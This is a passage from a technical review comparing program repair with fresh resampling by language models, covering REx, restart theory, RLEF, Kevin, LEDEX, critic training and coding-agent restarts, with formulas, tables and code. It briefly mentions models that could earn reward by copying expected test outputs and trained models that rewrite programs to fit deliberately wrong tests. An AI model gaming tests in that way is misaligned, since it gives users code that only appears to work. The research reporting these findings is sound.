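For each program, REx keeps a probability distribution over the unknown chance that a repair of it will succeed. It uses the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). If the program passes a share h of the tests and N repairs of it have failed, then

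α = 1 + C·h

β = 1 + C·(1 − h) + N,

where C is a constant that the user sets. The share of tests passed therefore counts as much as C earlier repairs of which a share h succeeded. Each real failure adds 1 to β and lowers the estimate. A larger C makes the search greedier, because it takes more failures to outweigh a good test result.

REx then applies Thompson sampling. It draws one random value from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, so the chance of picking a program equals the probability, under the current estimates, that it is the best one to repair. Here is the whole algorithm:

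```python
def rex(task, C=20):
    programs = [EMPTY]
    failures = {EMPTY: 0}
    while True:
        draw = {}
        for p in programs:
            alpha, beta = 1, 1 + failures[p]
            if p is not EMPTY:
                alpha += C * share_passed(p, task)
                beta += C * (1 - share_passed(p, task))
            draw[p] = random.betavariate(alpha, beta)
        chosen = max(programs, key=draw.get)
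        new = repair(chosen, task)   # for EMPTY: write a new program
        if passes_all_tests(new, task):
            return new
        failures[chosen] += 1
        failures[new] = 0
        programs.append(new)
```

Fresh sampling enters as the repair of an empty program. An empty program has no test results, so Tang and colleagues set both terms with C to zero, which leaves Beta(1, 1 + N) after N failed fresh samples. (The short code listing in their paper has no special case for this. If the empty program counted as passing 0% of the tests, it would start at Beta(1, 21), and REx would rarely draw a fresh sample once it had a partly working program.)

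The table shows the estimates for C = 20.

| Next call | Failures so far | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program passing 80% of tests | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 |
| Repair the same program | 30 | Beta(17, 35) | 0.33 |
| Repair a program passing 40% | 0 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 |
| Repair a program passing 0% | 0 | Beta(1, 21) | 0.05 |
| Draw a fresh sample | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
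| Draw a fresh sample | 5 | Beta(1, 6) | 0.14 |
| Draw a fresh sample | 20 | Beta(1, 21) | 0.05 |

After 30 failed repairs, the program that passes 80% of the tests ranks below an untouched one that passes 40%. Its mean drops below the untouched program's mean of 0.41 at the 20th failure. The paper gives the mean as (1 + C·h)/(2 + 2C + N), but the denominator should be α + β, which equals 2 + C + N, so the 2C is a misprint for C. The misprint doesn't affect the search, which uses the distributions, not the formula for the mean.

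These means are much too high to be real success rates. GPT-4 repaired 9% to 29% of its failed programs on APPS, depending on difficulty. The overestimate matters little for choosing among repairs, which only requires the right order, but it affects the choice between a repair and a fresh sample. After the first program fails, the chance that REx draws a second fresh sample is 91% if the first passed no tests, 36% if it passed 40% of them and 6% if it passed 80%. These figures are the same for every model and benchmark, although the break-even rule r/a > s/b depends on how well the model repairs and writes programs. REx also treats all calls as equally expensive.

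Anchoring can weaken the penalty for failed repairs. If the model returns a near copy of a program that passes 80% of the tests, REx adds the copy to its list with a mean of 0.77 and no failed repairs counted against it. REx may then try to repair one copy after another while the estimate for the original falls. In one search tree that Tang and colleagues published, the model wrote a dozen programs that passed 80% of the tests before it wrote one that passed them all.

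### What REx saved

Tang and colleagues tested REx mainly with GPT-4 in three domains. The first was APPS. The second was a set of 40 ARC puzzles with hints written by people, in which the program has to turn one grid of colours into another. In the third, the model had to find loop invariants, conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop and that software can use to prove a program correct. An automatic prover checked each proposed invariant and returned counterexamples.

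Three simpler methods served as baselines for REx. Greedy search always repairs the program that passes the most tests. Breadth-first search gives every program the same number of repairs before going deeper. Fixed-width search samples a set number of initial programs and repairs them in turn.

| Tasks | Limit on model calls | Reduction in calls with REx |
|---|---|---|
| APPS, competition | 300 | about 2 times fewer |
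| Loop invariants | 300 | 2 to 5 times fewer |
| ARC | 64 | 1.1 to 1.6 times fewer |
| APPS, introductory | 300 | none |

For APPS and ARC, the reductions are relative to the best earlier method based on a language model, and for loop invariants, to the best of the three simple methods. By the end of the budget, REx had usually solved only slightly more problems than the others. On loop invariants, it solved 28 of 38 problems (73.7%), compared with 60.5% for a solver built for that benchmark.

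REx also needs less tuning. With C = 20, it ranked among the top four settings on loop invariants, ARC, and competition and interview problems. Fixed-width search did nearly as well as REx on competition problems and ARC but was the worst method on loop invariants. But on introductory problems, REx with C = 20 ranked 11th of 12 settings, and greedy search ranked first.

Of the three simple methods, fixed-width search with 100 first programs comes closest to plain resampling, because its first 100 calls only sample new programs. It ranked at or near the bottom on loop invariants and competition problems. This suggests that repair was worth its share of the budget there, but the ranking covers all 300 calls, so it doesn't directly compare repair with resampling.

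### How much the share of passed tests reveals

REx scores programs by the share of visible tests they pass, which is a crude measure. The broken `all_far_apart` passes one of its two visible tests by luck, yet REx would score it higher than a program with a nearly correct loop that crashes on both tests because of one typo.

Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, measured how much test results and repair counts help a search. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B propose several edits to each failed program and carry out all of them, repeating this down to a fixed depth. They then replayed different search methods on the same 5,001 repair trees, each of which contained a fix. Random choice needed 16.5 repairs on average to find one. The best method that used only test results and repair counts, AB-MCTS from *Wider or Deeper?* (2025), needed 14.6, or 12% fewer. AB-MCTS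 decides at each point in the tree whether to generate another candidate or refine an existing one. REx used the fewest output tokens of the existing methods, only about 10% fewer than random choice.

Sharony and colleagues' own method, CodeTriage, needed 11.5 repairs. It uses a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that reads the test output, the diagnosis and a short description of a proposed edit before the larger model writes the new program. The small model predicts how many repairs it would take to reach a fix by that route. If b more repairs are possible before the depth limit, and F(m) is the predicted chance of a fix within m of them, the edit's score is

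[F(1) + F(2) + … + F(b)] / b.

Suppose three repairs remain. One edit has a 30% chance of fixing the program immediately and no chance later, so its score is 0.30. Another can't fix it immediately but has a 20% chance within two repairs and a 50% chance within three, so its score is 0.23. CodeTriage starts with the first edit, although the second is more likely to lead to a fix eventually. Ranking edits only by their chance of eventual success raised the average number of repairs by 4%.

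Most of the useful information was in the text. On a separate set of trees, the full model needed 11.8 repairs. It needed 13.6 without the test output and diagnosis, and 14.4 without the description of the edit. Without any of this text, it had only the share of tests passed and a few similar numbers, and it needed 17.1 repairs, no better than random choice in the main test.

The gain was much smaller when the same small model guided 11 other coding models. With up to 16 repairs, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of the tasks and REx 83.8%. Both needed fewer than five repairs on average, so a better repair order could help only a little. The searches in this study also started from a failed program and never sampled a new one, so they can't show when to start over. *GraphAHA* (2026) addresses the choice between these options by learning the value of sampling, repair and further reasoning at each point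 in the search.

### The Debugging Decay Index

A simpler approach is to fix in advance the number of repairs after which the model should start over. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, set this number by measuring how quickly a model's repairs stop working. They fit the success rate at attempt t with an exponential curve,

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of tasks that the first program solves and λ is the rate of decline. The curve has lost θ percent of its initial height at

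t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ,

which they round up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. The curve falls by half at ln(2)/1.11 = 0.62 and by 80% at ln(5)/1.11 = 1.44, so the model should start over at the first retry or the second, depending on the threshold. A fresh start clears the conversation and leaves only the original task.

They tested fresh starts on HumanEval with nine models, allowing six programs per task with or without a restart.

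| Model | λ | Retry at 50% and 80% decline | Repair only (% solved) | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 1, 2 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.97 | 1, 2 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.95 | 1, 2 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.93 | 1, 2 | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.77 | 1, 3 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Devstral 24B | 0.64 | 2, 3 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
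| Mistral | 0.53 | 2, 4 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.46 | 2, 4 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Codestral 22B | 0.34 | 3, 5 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |

Adnan and Kuhn's claim that every model improved is true for the later restart, but with the earlier one Devstral and Codestral each solved one problem fewer. Small differences in the table mean little. Codestral's 80% point comes at the fifth and last retry, so the restart can have changed at most one attempt per task. Variation between runs probably accounts for most of the four extra problems Codestral solved, but it less easily explains the gains of 13 to 16 problems for Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral.

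For six of the nine models, the earlier restart worked better than the later one. These models might have done better still by resampling every time, but Adnan and Kuhn didn't test this. Their experiment therefore shows that restarting helps, but not that the index gives the best time to restart.

### Does repair get worse, or do only hard tasks remain?

According to the paper's abstract, most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. The fitted curves don't establish this, partly because each curve begins with the first program, which isn't a repair. The first drop therefore compares writing a program with fixing one.

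The other problem is selection. E(t) appears to be the share of still-unsolved tasks that attempt t solves, since this reading reproduces the final scores (for Devstral it predicts 94.6%, and the measured score was 94.5%). That share falls even if the model's ability never changes, because the easy tasks tend to be solved first. In the earlier example, fresh samples solve half the tasks with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.05. The first six samples solve 42.5%, 18%, 8%, 6%, 5% and 5% of the tasks still unsolved at that point. An exponential curve fits these numbers very well, with an R² of 0.97 and a λ of 0.74, close to the values for Phi-4 and Devstral, even though the samples are independent and the chance of solving each task stays constant.

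Fresh samples on the failed tasks can help show whether the models were stuck or the remaining tasks were too hard. If only hard tasks remain, starting over should work no better than another repair, so the large gains from restarting suggest that some models were stuck. Adnan and Kuhn's experiment with traces also suggests this. Fresh samples drawn later in that experiment solved half of the leftover HumanEval tasks and 22% of those from BigCodeBench, although a second repair loop would have solved some of them too. On LiveCodeBench, fresh samples solved only 6.5% of the leftover tasks, so most of those were too hard for the models.

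*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) used restarts in a similar way on reasoning problems, giving each new attempt a larger token limit. Ministral-3 solved none of the problems with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, so it had needed more tokens. Gemma-4 solved only 10% to 12% at every limit. Before choosing a restart rule, a user could test whether larger limits help on a sample of failed programming tasks.

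### The theory of restarts

Computer scientists studied restarts long before language models. A Las Vegas algorithm always finds a correct answer in the end, but its running time is random. If some runs get stuck for a long time, it can pay to stop a run and begin again with new random choices. Let X be the length of a run that is left alone. Restarting after every L steps takes

E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L)

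steps on average, which is the expected length of one shortened run divided by its chance of success.

Suppose that on some task the first program passes with probability 0.2, the first repair with probability 0.3 and each later repair with probability 0.05. Drawing only new samples takes 1/0.2 = 5 programs on average. Repairing each failed sample once before drawing a new one takes (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 4.1. Allowing two repairs takes 5.0, and repairing the first program until it passes takes 13. The best policy for this task is therefore to try one repair and then draw a new program. If every program, new or repaired, had the same chance of passing, all these policies would take the same number of programs on average.

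The best cutoff depends on how X is distributed, which the user usually doesn't know. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that one schedule works reasonably well for every distribution. Its runs have lengths

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

If the best fixed cutoff takes ℓ steps on average, this schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, and no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The logarithm arises because the schedule divides its steps evenly among different run lengths, so whichever length is right gets an equal share. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 of the 32 steps.

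In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) tested the Luby schedule on a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and refined programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. From 52 runs, they estimated how many iterations different schedules would need to reach a target score. With a unit of five iterations, the Luby schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed cutoff, which they could identify only in hindsight. With a unit of one iteration, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because too much of the budget went to runs that ended before refinement could help.

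The data also show that looking only one step ahead can be misleading. For about the first four iterations, restarting gave a larger expected gain than continuing. But runs of 10 to 20 iterations used the budget best, because later refinements built on earlier ones.

Several assumptions of the theorem fail when a model repairs code. The theorem applies to Las Vegas algorithms, which always succeed eventually, but a model may have almost no chance on a task, and then any schedule will probably use the whole budget without solving it. The theorem also requires that the user can recognise success, which incomplete tests don't guarantee. Finally, it assumes that every step takes the same amount of computation and that steps run one at a time, but a repair often uses more tokens than a fresh sample, and a user can draw many fresh samples at once.

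Small budgets are another difficulty. A budget of six programs covers runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, or five fresh samples and one repair. At that size the schedule is nearly plain resampling, and a guarantee with an unspecified constant is little help in judging whether that is a good choice.

The theorem also assumes less knowledge than a user normally has. The schedule ignores a failed program's test results, although they may show that it is nearly correct. Users also have records from other tasks. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) studied how to choose one schedule for a whole set of problems, which is closer to the situation of someone running a coding system. The Debugging Decay Index also uses data from many tasks, but only their average decline. In the example with constant success rates of 0.8 and 0.05, the average declines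 steeply even though no cutoff is better than any other.

The assumption that runs on a given task are independent holds if the model keeps nothing from earlier runs. Even so, restarting on weak evidence can do harm. For coding agents, *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that, in all four settings it tested, continuing a run worked better than restarting it based on a learned prediction of failure.

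### Parallel samples with a few repairs each

A user can also divide the budget in advance by sampling many programs in parallel and repairing each one a few times. *S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) samples 16 programs and gives each up to two rounds of repair, stopping early for any that passes the public tests. To choose which program to submit, the system runs the programs on new inputs and groups the programs that behave alike. For each pair of groups, a model writes an input meant to make them differ, the system runs one program from each group on it, and the model judges which result is right. The model doesn't have to predict the correct output in advance, which is the most common source of errors in self-written tests.

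The table shows the percentage of 511 LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | One program | Vote among 16 samples | One program, two repairs | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 51.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 69.1 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 76.5 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 85.3 |

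The methods have very different budgets. S\* can write 48 programs per problem, plus the calls for selection, while the vote uses 16 programs and repair uses at most three. The vote is also at a disadvantage because it chooses the most common behaviour without filtering by the public tests. For the last three models in the table, GPT-4o mini wrote the repairs, which may be why repair lowered QwQ's score.

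Separate experiments on a smaller set of problems measured what each part contributes, and more samples helped most. The share of problems for which QwQ produced at least one correct program rose from about 50% with one sample to 80% with 32. With eight samples, two rounds of repair raised QwQ's result only from 72.6% to 74.2%, and further rounds added little for any model. If the gain from sampling is linear in the logarithm of the number of samples, about two more samples would have matched the gain from repair, which could use up to 16 programs.

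Selection contributed more than repair did in that case. Averaged over four models, choosing at random among the programs that passed the public tests scored 53.8%, and S\*'s method scored 57.5%. Choosing with generated tests also helped somewhat, since the four scores in Li and colleagues' table average 55.3%. They report that average as 53.1% and say that generated tests didn't help.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) applies the same combination to real bug reports. It ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times on each report in SWE-bench Verified. In each run, the model first wrote a script to reproduce the bug, then edited the code and revised both the edit and the script based on the script's output. Each stage could take up to eight iterations.

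With the full budget, at least one of the ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the reports. Ehrlich and colleagues also varied the number of runs and the number of iterations in each run. The first few iterations helped a lot. Beyond that, spending about the same amount on more runs or on longer ones produced a correct edit about equally often. This is the most direct evidence in either study on how to divide a budget, and it suggests that the exact division matters little once each run includes a few repairs.

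A CodeMonkeys run ends when the model approves its own edit, so raising the iteration limit doesn't help if the model has approved a wrong one. A new run can still produce a correct edit, but it also adds a candidate, which makes the final choice harder. Picking one of the ten edits at random would solve 45.8% of the reports. CodeMonkeys solved 57.4% by keeping the three edits that passed the most generated tests and letting the model write further tests to choose among them. This gain over random choice is about half of what perfect selection would achieve, and selection accounted for only 6% of the total cost of $2,292.

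The cost of a new run also depends on how much work it can share with other runs. Before the first run, a cheaper model read every Python file outside the test folders to find the relevant ones, which took 15% of the budget. All ten runs used the result. If each run had repeated the search, the ten searches would have cost about $3,300, more than everything else combined, and new runs would have looked much worse compared with further repairs.

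## Training models to repair

Most of the comparisons so far used models that weren't specially trained to repair programs, which may be why repair lost to resampling. Two experiments tested this by comparing the two methods with an equal number of programs, and in both, training gave repair a clear lead. Training usually improved fresh samples too, so repair's lead doesn't come mainly from resampling getting worse.

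### Rewarding a whole repair session

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. In the simplest version for code, the model writes one program and tests determine the reward. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, rewarded a session of up to three programs instead. Each training session works like this:

```python
def session(task, model, limit=3):
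    messages = [task.description]
    for turn in range(limit):
        program = model.write(messages)
        failures = run(program, task.visible_tests)
        if not failures:
            break
        messages += [program, failures]
    return 1 if passes(program, task.all_tests) else -1
```

Each reply without valid code also lowers the reward by 0.2, and a further penalty keeps the model close to the original. A second network predicts the reward at each point in the session. Training makes the model's replies more likely if the session turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse.

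The final reward includes hidden tests so that the model can't earn it by copying expected outputs. Copying would be easy on CodeContests, where many problems have only one visible test.

A failed first program can receive a positive reward if the session ends in success. This lets the model learn which revisions work, but it also rewards success on the third program as much as success on the first.

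### RLEF on competition problems

Gehring and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on about 12,700 CodeContests problems. They compared repair with fresh sampling, allowing three programs and one submission per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark and model | Fresh samples, before | Repair, before | Fresh samples, after | Repair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
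| CodeContests, 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval+, 8B | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval+, 70B | 73.2 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MBPP+, 8B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| MBPP+, 70B | 66.9 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

Before training, repair and independent sampling were nearly tied on CodeContests. Afterwards, repair led by 6.3 points for the 8B model and 9.8 for the 70B model. With larger budgets of ten submissions and up to 100 programs, repair sessions of three, five or ten programs all beat independent samples, and sessions of five did best.

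The lead was smaller on the other two benchmarks, which the models hadn't trained on. For the 70B model on HumanEval+, training raised both methods' scores by the same 5.4 points. Some of what the model learned therefore seems specific to competition problems or to the form of their feedback.

Some of the improvement in repair came from training that didn't include repair. When Gehring and colleagues trained the 70B model to write single programs, its score with repair rose from 27.5% to 32.9%. Training on whole sessions raised it to 40.1%, so a little over half of the 12.6-point gain required practice at repair. For the 8B model, training on single programs barely helped.

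Training models to imitate successful programs didn't raise their scores either. Gehring and colleagues collected 313,639 successful sessions from the untrained 70B model and trained both the 8B and 70B models to reproduce the final programs. With repair, the 8B model then scored 10.0% and the 70B model 27.2%, both slightly lower than before this training.

Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate ignores the compute used for longer repair prompts and for training. Training the 70B model took 2,304 GPUs about 20 hours, or 46,000 GPU-hours, so it could save compute overall only if the model were then used on a large number of tasks.

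### How much the trained models rely on feedback

A trained model might do better at repair just by writing more varied programs, without using the test output. To check this, Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with test results from an incorrect solution to a different problem. The session still stopped when a program passed the real visible tests.

With unrelated feedback, the trained models fixed far fewer errors and solved fewer problems per session, and the drop was larger in longer sessions. But the chance that at least one of ten sessions succeeded fell only slightly. Useful feedback mainly made individual sessions more reliable, because even without it the models tried a series of different programs, and over ten sessions one of those programs often worked.

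This control is harsher than a neutral placebo because it describes faults that the program doesn't have, so it may overstate how much true feedback helps. A second experiment removed the feedback during training and told the 8B model only to try again. That model scored 10.9%, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with feedback. Part of the difference may be because the model trained without feedback also had to write three programs every time, even if an earlier one had passed the visible tests.

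Training also reduced anchoring. The original models often returned the same program despite an error message, while the trained ones made larger changes.

### Kevin and credit for early attempts

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write and improve GPU kernels on 180 KernelBench tasks. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

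Unlike RLEF, this method gives each kernel in a chain its own reward. If s_i is the score of kernel i, the reward for kernel t is

R_t = s_t + 0.4·s_(t+1) + 0.4²·s_(t+2) + …

Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but runs at half PyTorch's speed, and the third runs 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8, and their rewards are 0.61, 1.52 and 1.80. The first kernel gets a reward despite being wrong because it led to the others. Training then compares each reward with the average reward of all 64 kernels written for that task (16 chains of four).

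Baronio and colleagues considered two simpler rules. The first rewards each kernel only for its own score, so a wrong kernel that leads to a fast one earns nothing. The second gives every kernel the best score in its chain, regardless of what each one contributed. They also trained a version of the model on single kernels, and its reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. They attribute this partly to kernels that scored 0 even though they were one small fix away from working.

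The evaluation used 100 new tasks, with 128 kernels per task for every strategy. The table shows the average speedup of the best kernel, counting a task with no correct kernel as 0, and the percentage of tasks with a correct kernel.

| Training | 128 fresh samples | 32 chains of 4 | 16 chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 (54%) | 0.47 (52%) | 0.53 (57%) |
| Single kernels | 0.70 (73%) | 0.81 (79%) | 0.85 (82%) |
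| Chains | 0.65 (76%) | 1.02 (83%) | 1.10 (82%) |

Before training, sequential refinement beat fresh sampling by 26% in average speedup. This advantage stayed roughly the same, at 21%, after training on single kernels, but rose to 69% after training on chains. So practice with feedback improved refinement itself, in addition to making the model better at writing kernels.

Most of that advantage is in speed. For the model trained on chains, refinement produced a correct kernel for only six more tasks than fresh sampling. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that training helps a model improve working programs than that it helps fix broken ones.

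### Supervised training for smaller models

Supervised training can also teach models to repair programs if the examples are good enough. For *LEDEX* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues collected wrong programs from StarCoder and CodeLlama models and had GPT-3.5 explain and repair them. They kept the 13,735 repairs that passed all the tests, along with their explanations. They trained the smaller models on these examples, without training them to write the wrong programs, and then applied reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the explanation and the repair.

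Supervised training raised the share of wrong programs that StarCoder-15B could repair from 6.9% to 16.3%, averaged over four benchmarks, and reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5%. The training worked better than RLEF's attempt at imitation, perhaps because the examples were repairs by a stronger model. CodeLlama-7B improved less when it learned from its own repairs.

Jiang and colleagues allowed one repair of each failed program. The equal-budget baseline would be two fresh samples. They didn't report the success rate for two samples, but their scores for one and ten samples allow an estimate. The table shows the percentage of MBPP problems that StarCoder-15B solved.

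| Stage of training | One sample | Ten samples | Two samples, estimated | One sample and one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 69.6 | 49 (42–55) | 40.6 |
| After supervised training | 47.4 | 70.3 | 56 (51–63) | 56.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 70.7 | 57 (52–64) | 58.0 |

The estimates assume that success rates across tasks follow a Beta distribution. The ranges in brackets hold for any distribution that matches the two published scores. Before training, repair scored below even the low end of the range for two fresh samples. Afterwards the two were about level. On HumanEval, the same estimate gives 41% for two samples and 34% for repair before training, and 50% and 52% after it. Training therefore removed repair's large disadvantage but didn't clearly make it the better method for this model.

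In *CYCLE*, Ding, Min and colleagues (2024) trained even smaller models, with 350 million to 3 billion parameters, to refine their own programs. Performance improved by up to 63.5%, and the models' first programs were as good as before or better.

### Did training weaken the fresh samples?

Training could also make repair look better by making fresh samples less varied, which would weaken the baseline that repair is compared against. Suppose a model solves one task with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1. If training changes these to 0.95 and 0.01, the average success rate of a single sample rises from 30% to 48%. But the average chance that at least one of ten samples succeeds falls from 83% to 55%, because the model now rarely produces a program that solves the second task.

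Some of the results fit this explanation. In the LEDEX table, supervised training raised StarCoder's one-sample score by almost 10 points but its ten-sample score by less than 1. In *Kevin*, the model trained on single kernels gained less from additional chains than the untrained model did, while the model trained on chains kept improving.

Gehring and colleagues also suspect a loss of variety. RLEF raised the 70B model's score by only 4.2 points with 100 programs and ten submissions, compared with 12.6 points with three programs and one submission. This is weak evidence because a weaker model has many more chances to succeed with 100 programs and ten submissions, so the benefit of training would probably shrink even if variety stayed the same.

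Training mostly improved the results of fresh sampling, and less variety would explain repair's lead only if it had made those results worse. In RLEF, the 70B model's score on the CodeContests test set rose by 4.1 points with three fresh samples and by 12.7 with repair. In *Kevin*, 128 fresh kernels did much better after either kind of training. Even when each strategy uses the model that suits it best, refinement reaches a speedup of 1.10 and fresh sampling only 0.70.

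The RLEF 8B model is the main exception. Its fresh samples lost 2.1 points on the test set, which accounts for just over a quarter of the 7.6-point swing towards repair. But on the 117 validation problems, fresh samples rose from 9.4% to 16.2%, almost matching repair at 17.2%. Gehring and colleagues chose the final version of the model by its validation results, so those scores are probably a little too high. Across the two sets, repair seems to have improved more than fresh sampling, but the size of its advantage in the 8B model is uncertain.

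Rewards for whole sessions might also encourage careless first programs. *MusaCoder* (2026) makes this argument about GPU kernels and bases its reward mainly on the first attempt, using later ones as extra guidance. The Kevin results show a small effect of this kind. With fresh samples, the model trained on chains did slightly worse than the one trained on single kernels (0.65 versus 0.70). The 8B model's drop in RLEF probably has another cause, because training on single programs lowered its test score with fresh samples by about as much.

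### Training a separate critic

Another option is to train only the model that writes the diagnosis. The model that writes the programs stays the same, so its fresh samples can't become less varied. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CTRL, which trains a critic to read a problem and a program, describe what is wrong and judge whether the program is correct. During training, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the coding model uses each one to revise the program. A critique gets a reward if the revised program passes the tests.

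The critic receives no test results when it is used. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved CodeContests problems after one revision with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.9 |
| Untrained critique, no test results | 8.4 |
| Test output | 9.0 |
| Untrained critique based on test output | 11.8 |
| Trained critique, no test results | 11.8 |

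The trained critic did as well without tests as the untrained model did with them. The score reached 16.2% after five rounds. The same critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 25.5% in five rounds. Gains on easier problems were small.

The trained critic also suggested larger changes. The average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.31, where 1 means identical code, compared with 0.48 for the untrained critique. It also broke fewer correct programs. One side effect was that more programs timed out on LiveCodeBench, 16.6% after revision compared with 10.5% before.

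The main results have no resampling baseline. Five rounds can use six programs and five critiques, so a fair comparison would sample at least six new programs and have the same critic choose one. This would show whether the critic is more useful for guiding repairs or for recognising correct programs. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains these abilities separately, first judging correctness and then giving helpful feedback.

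### Newer training methods

Few of the 2026 results compare repair with resampling, as RLEF did. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made training more efficient by collecting repair sessions once, cutting them into partial sessions, and training the model to write only the next program. With up to eight revisions, this raised Qwen3 8B's score on LiveCodeBench from 32.3% to 38.5%, and that of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from 22.7% to 31.7%. *COBALT* ran 16 separate sessions on each problem, so their first programs could have provided a resampling baseline, but the main results don't include one.

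*ReflexiCoder* (2026) trains a model to check and correct its program without running any tests. The paper reports that the trained model uses about 40% fewer tokens than the base model when both work iteratively, mostly because its reasoning is shorter. Training can therefore reduce the tokens a repair uses as well as raise its success rate. Shorter reasoning could also reduce the tokens used by fresh samples, so the saving isn't by itself a reason to prefer repair over sampling.

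A small placebo-controlled test found no benefit from training on errors. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan had each version of a small model write four programs per task. The untrained version and the version trained on its own errors each passed the visible tests on 8 hard tasks. The placebo version, trained on errors matched to the wrong tasks, passed 10. These numbers are too small to rank the three. The training was also light and used limited data, so the result is weak evidence about large-scale reinforcement learning.

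Training on feedback can make models follow it even when it is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 problems, which made those tests wrong. They used GPT-5 as a judge to count how often models changed their programs to fit these tests. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 before training to 855 after. The trained model's success rate on these problems fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over eight revisions.

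Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data cut the count to 85. The success rate then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight revisions. The model scored slightly lower on ordinary LiveCodeBench problems, which Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute to it becoming too cautious about correct feedback.

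## Coding agents that continue, restart or inherit failed work

In most of the experiments so far, the failed attempt was a short program, and one model call could replace it. A coding agent fixing a bug in a repository may take a hundred steps, and a new attempt has to find the relevant code all over again. The agent's edits also stay on disk after the conversation that produced them ends, so there are more than two ways to go on:

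| Option | Conversation so far | Edits on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Kept | Kept |
| Handover with a summary | Replaced by the summary | Kept |
| New session on the same code | Dropped | Kept |
| Cold restart | Dropped | Dropped |

Decisions about a long run may also come earlier than decisions about a short program, which are made after it fails a test. The user may want to decide what to do halfway through the run, before there is anything to test, and then has to predict whether the run will fail.

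### Early signs of failure

*Continue or Restart?* (October 2026) tested such predictions on 147,002 recorded runs in four settings, each pairing a model with agent software. It measured each predictor by the chance that it scores a successful run higher than a failed one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

After 20,000 tokens, a predictor using simple counts of the agent's actions scored 0.61 in the main setting, compared with 0.57 for one using only features of the bug report. But these scores come from comparing runs on different tasks, so a predictor can score well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. A predictor using only the success rate of other attempts at the same task scored 0.97.

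When deciding whether to restart, it is useful to know whether this attempt is worse than another attempt at the same task would be. The counts scored about 0.50 on that comparison, as did a model with 0.6 billion parameters fine-tuned to read the bug report and the latest part of the run. The agents were already active before that point, having run tests in 88% of the runs in the main setting and edited code in 33%. The counts reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

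### Replaying cold restarts under a token cap

The researchers then estimated what restarts would have achieved, without running any agent again. They stopped a recorded run at 20,000 tokens and put another recorded run of the same task in its place:

```python
def replay(runs, first, should_stop, cap, point=20_000):
    if first.length <= point or not should_stop(first, point):
        return first.solved and first.length <= cap
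    others = [r for r in runs if r is not first]
    second = random.choice(others)
    return second.solved and point + second.length <= cap
```

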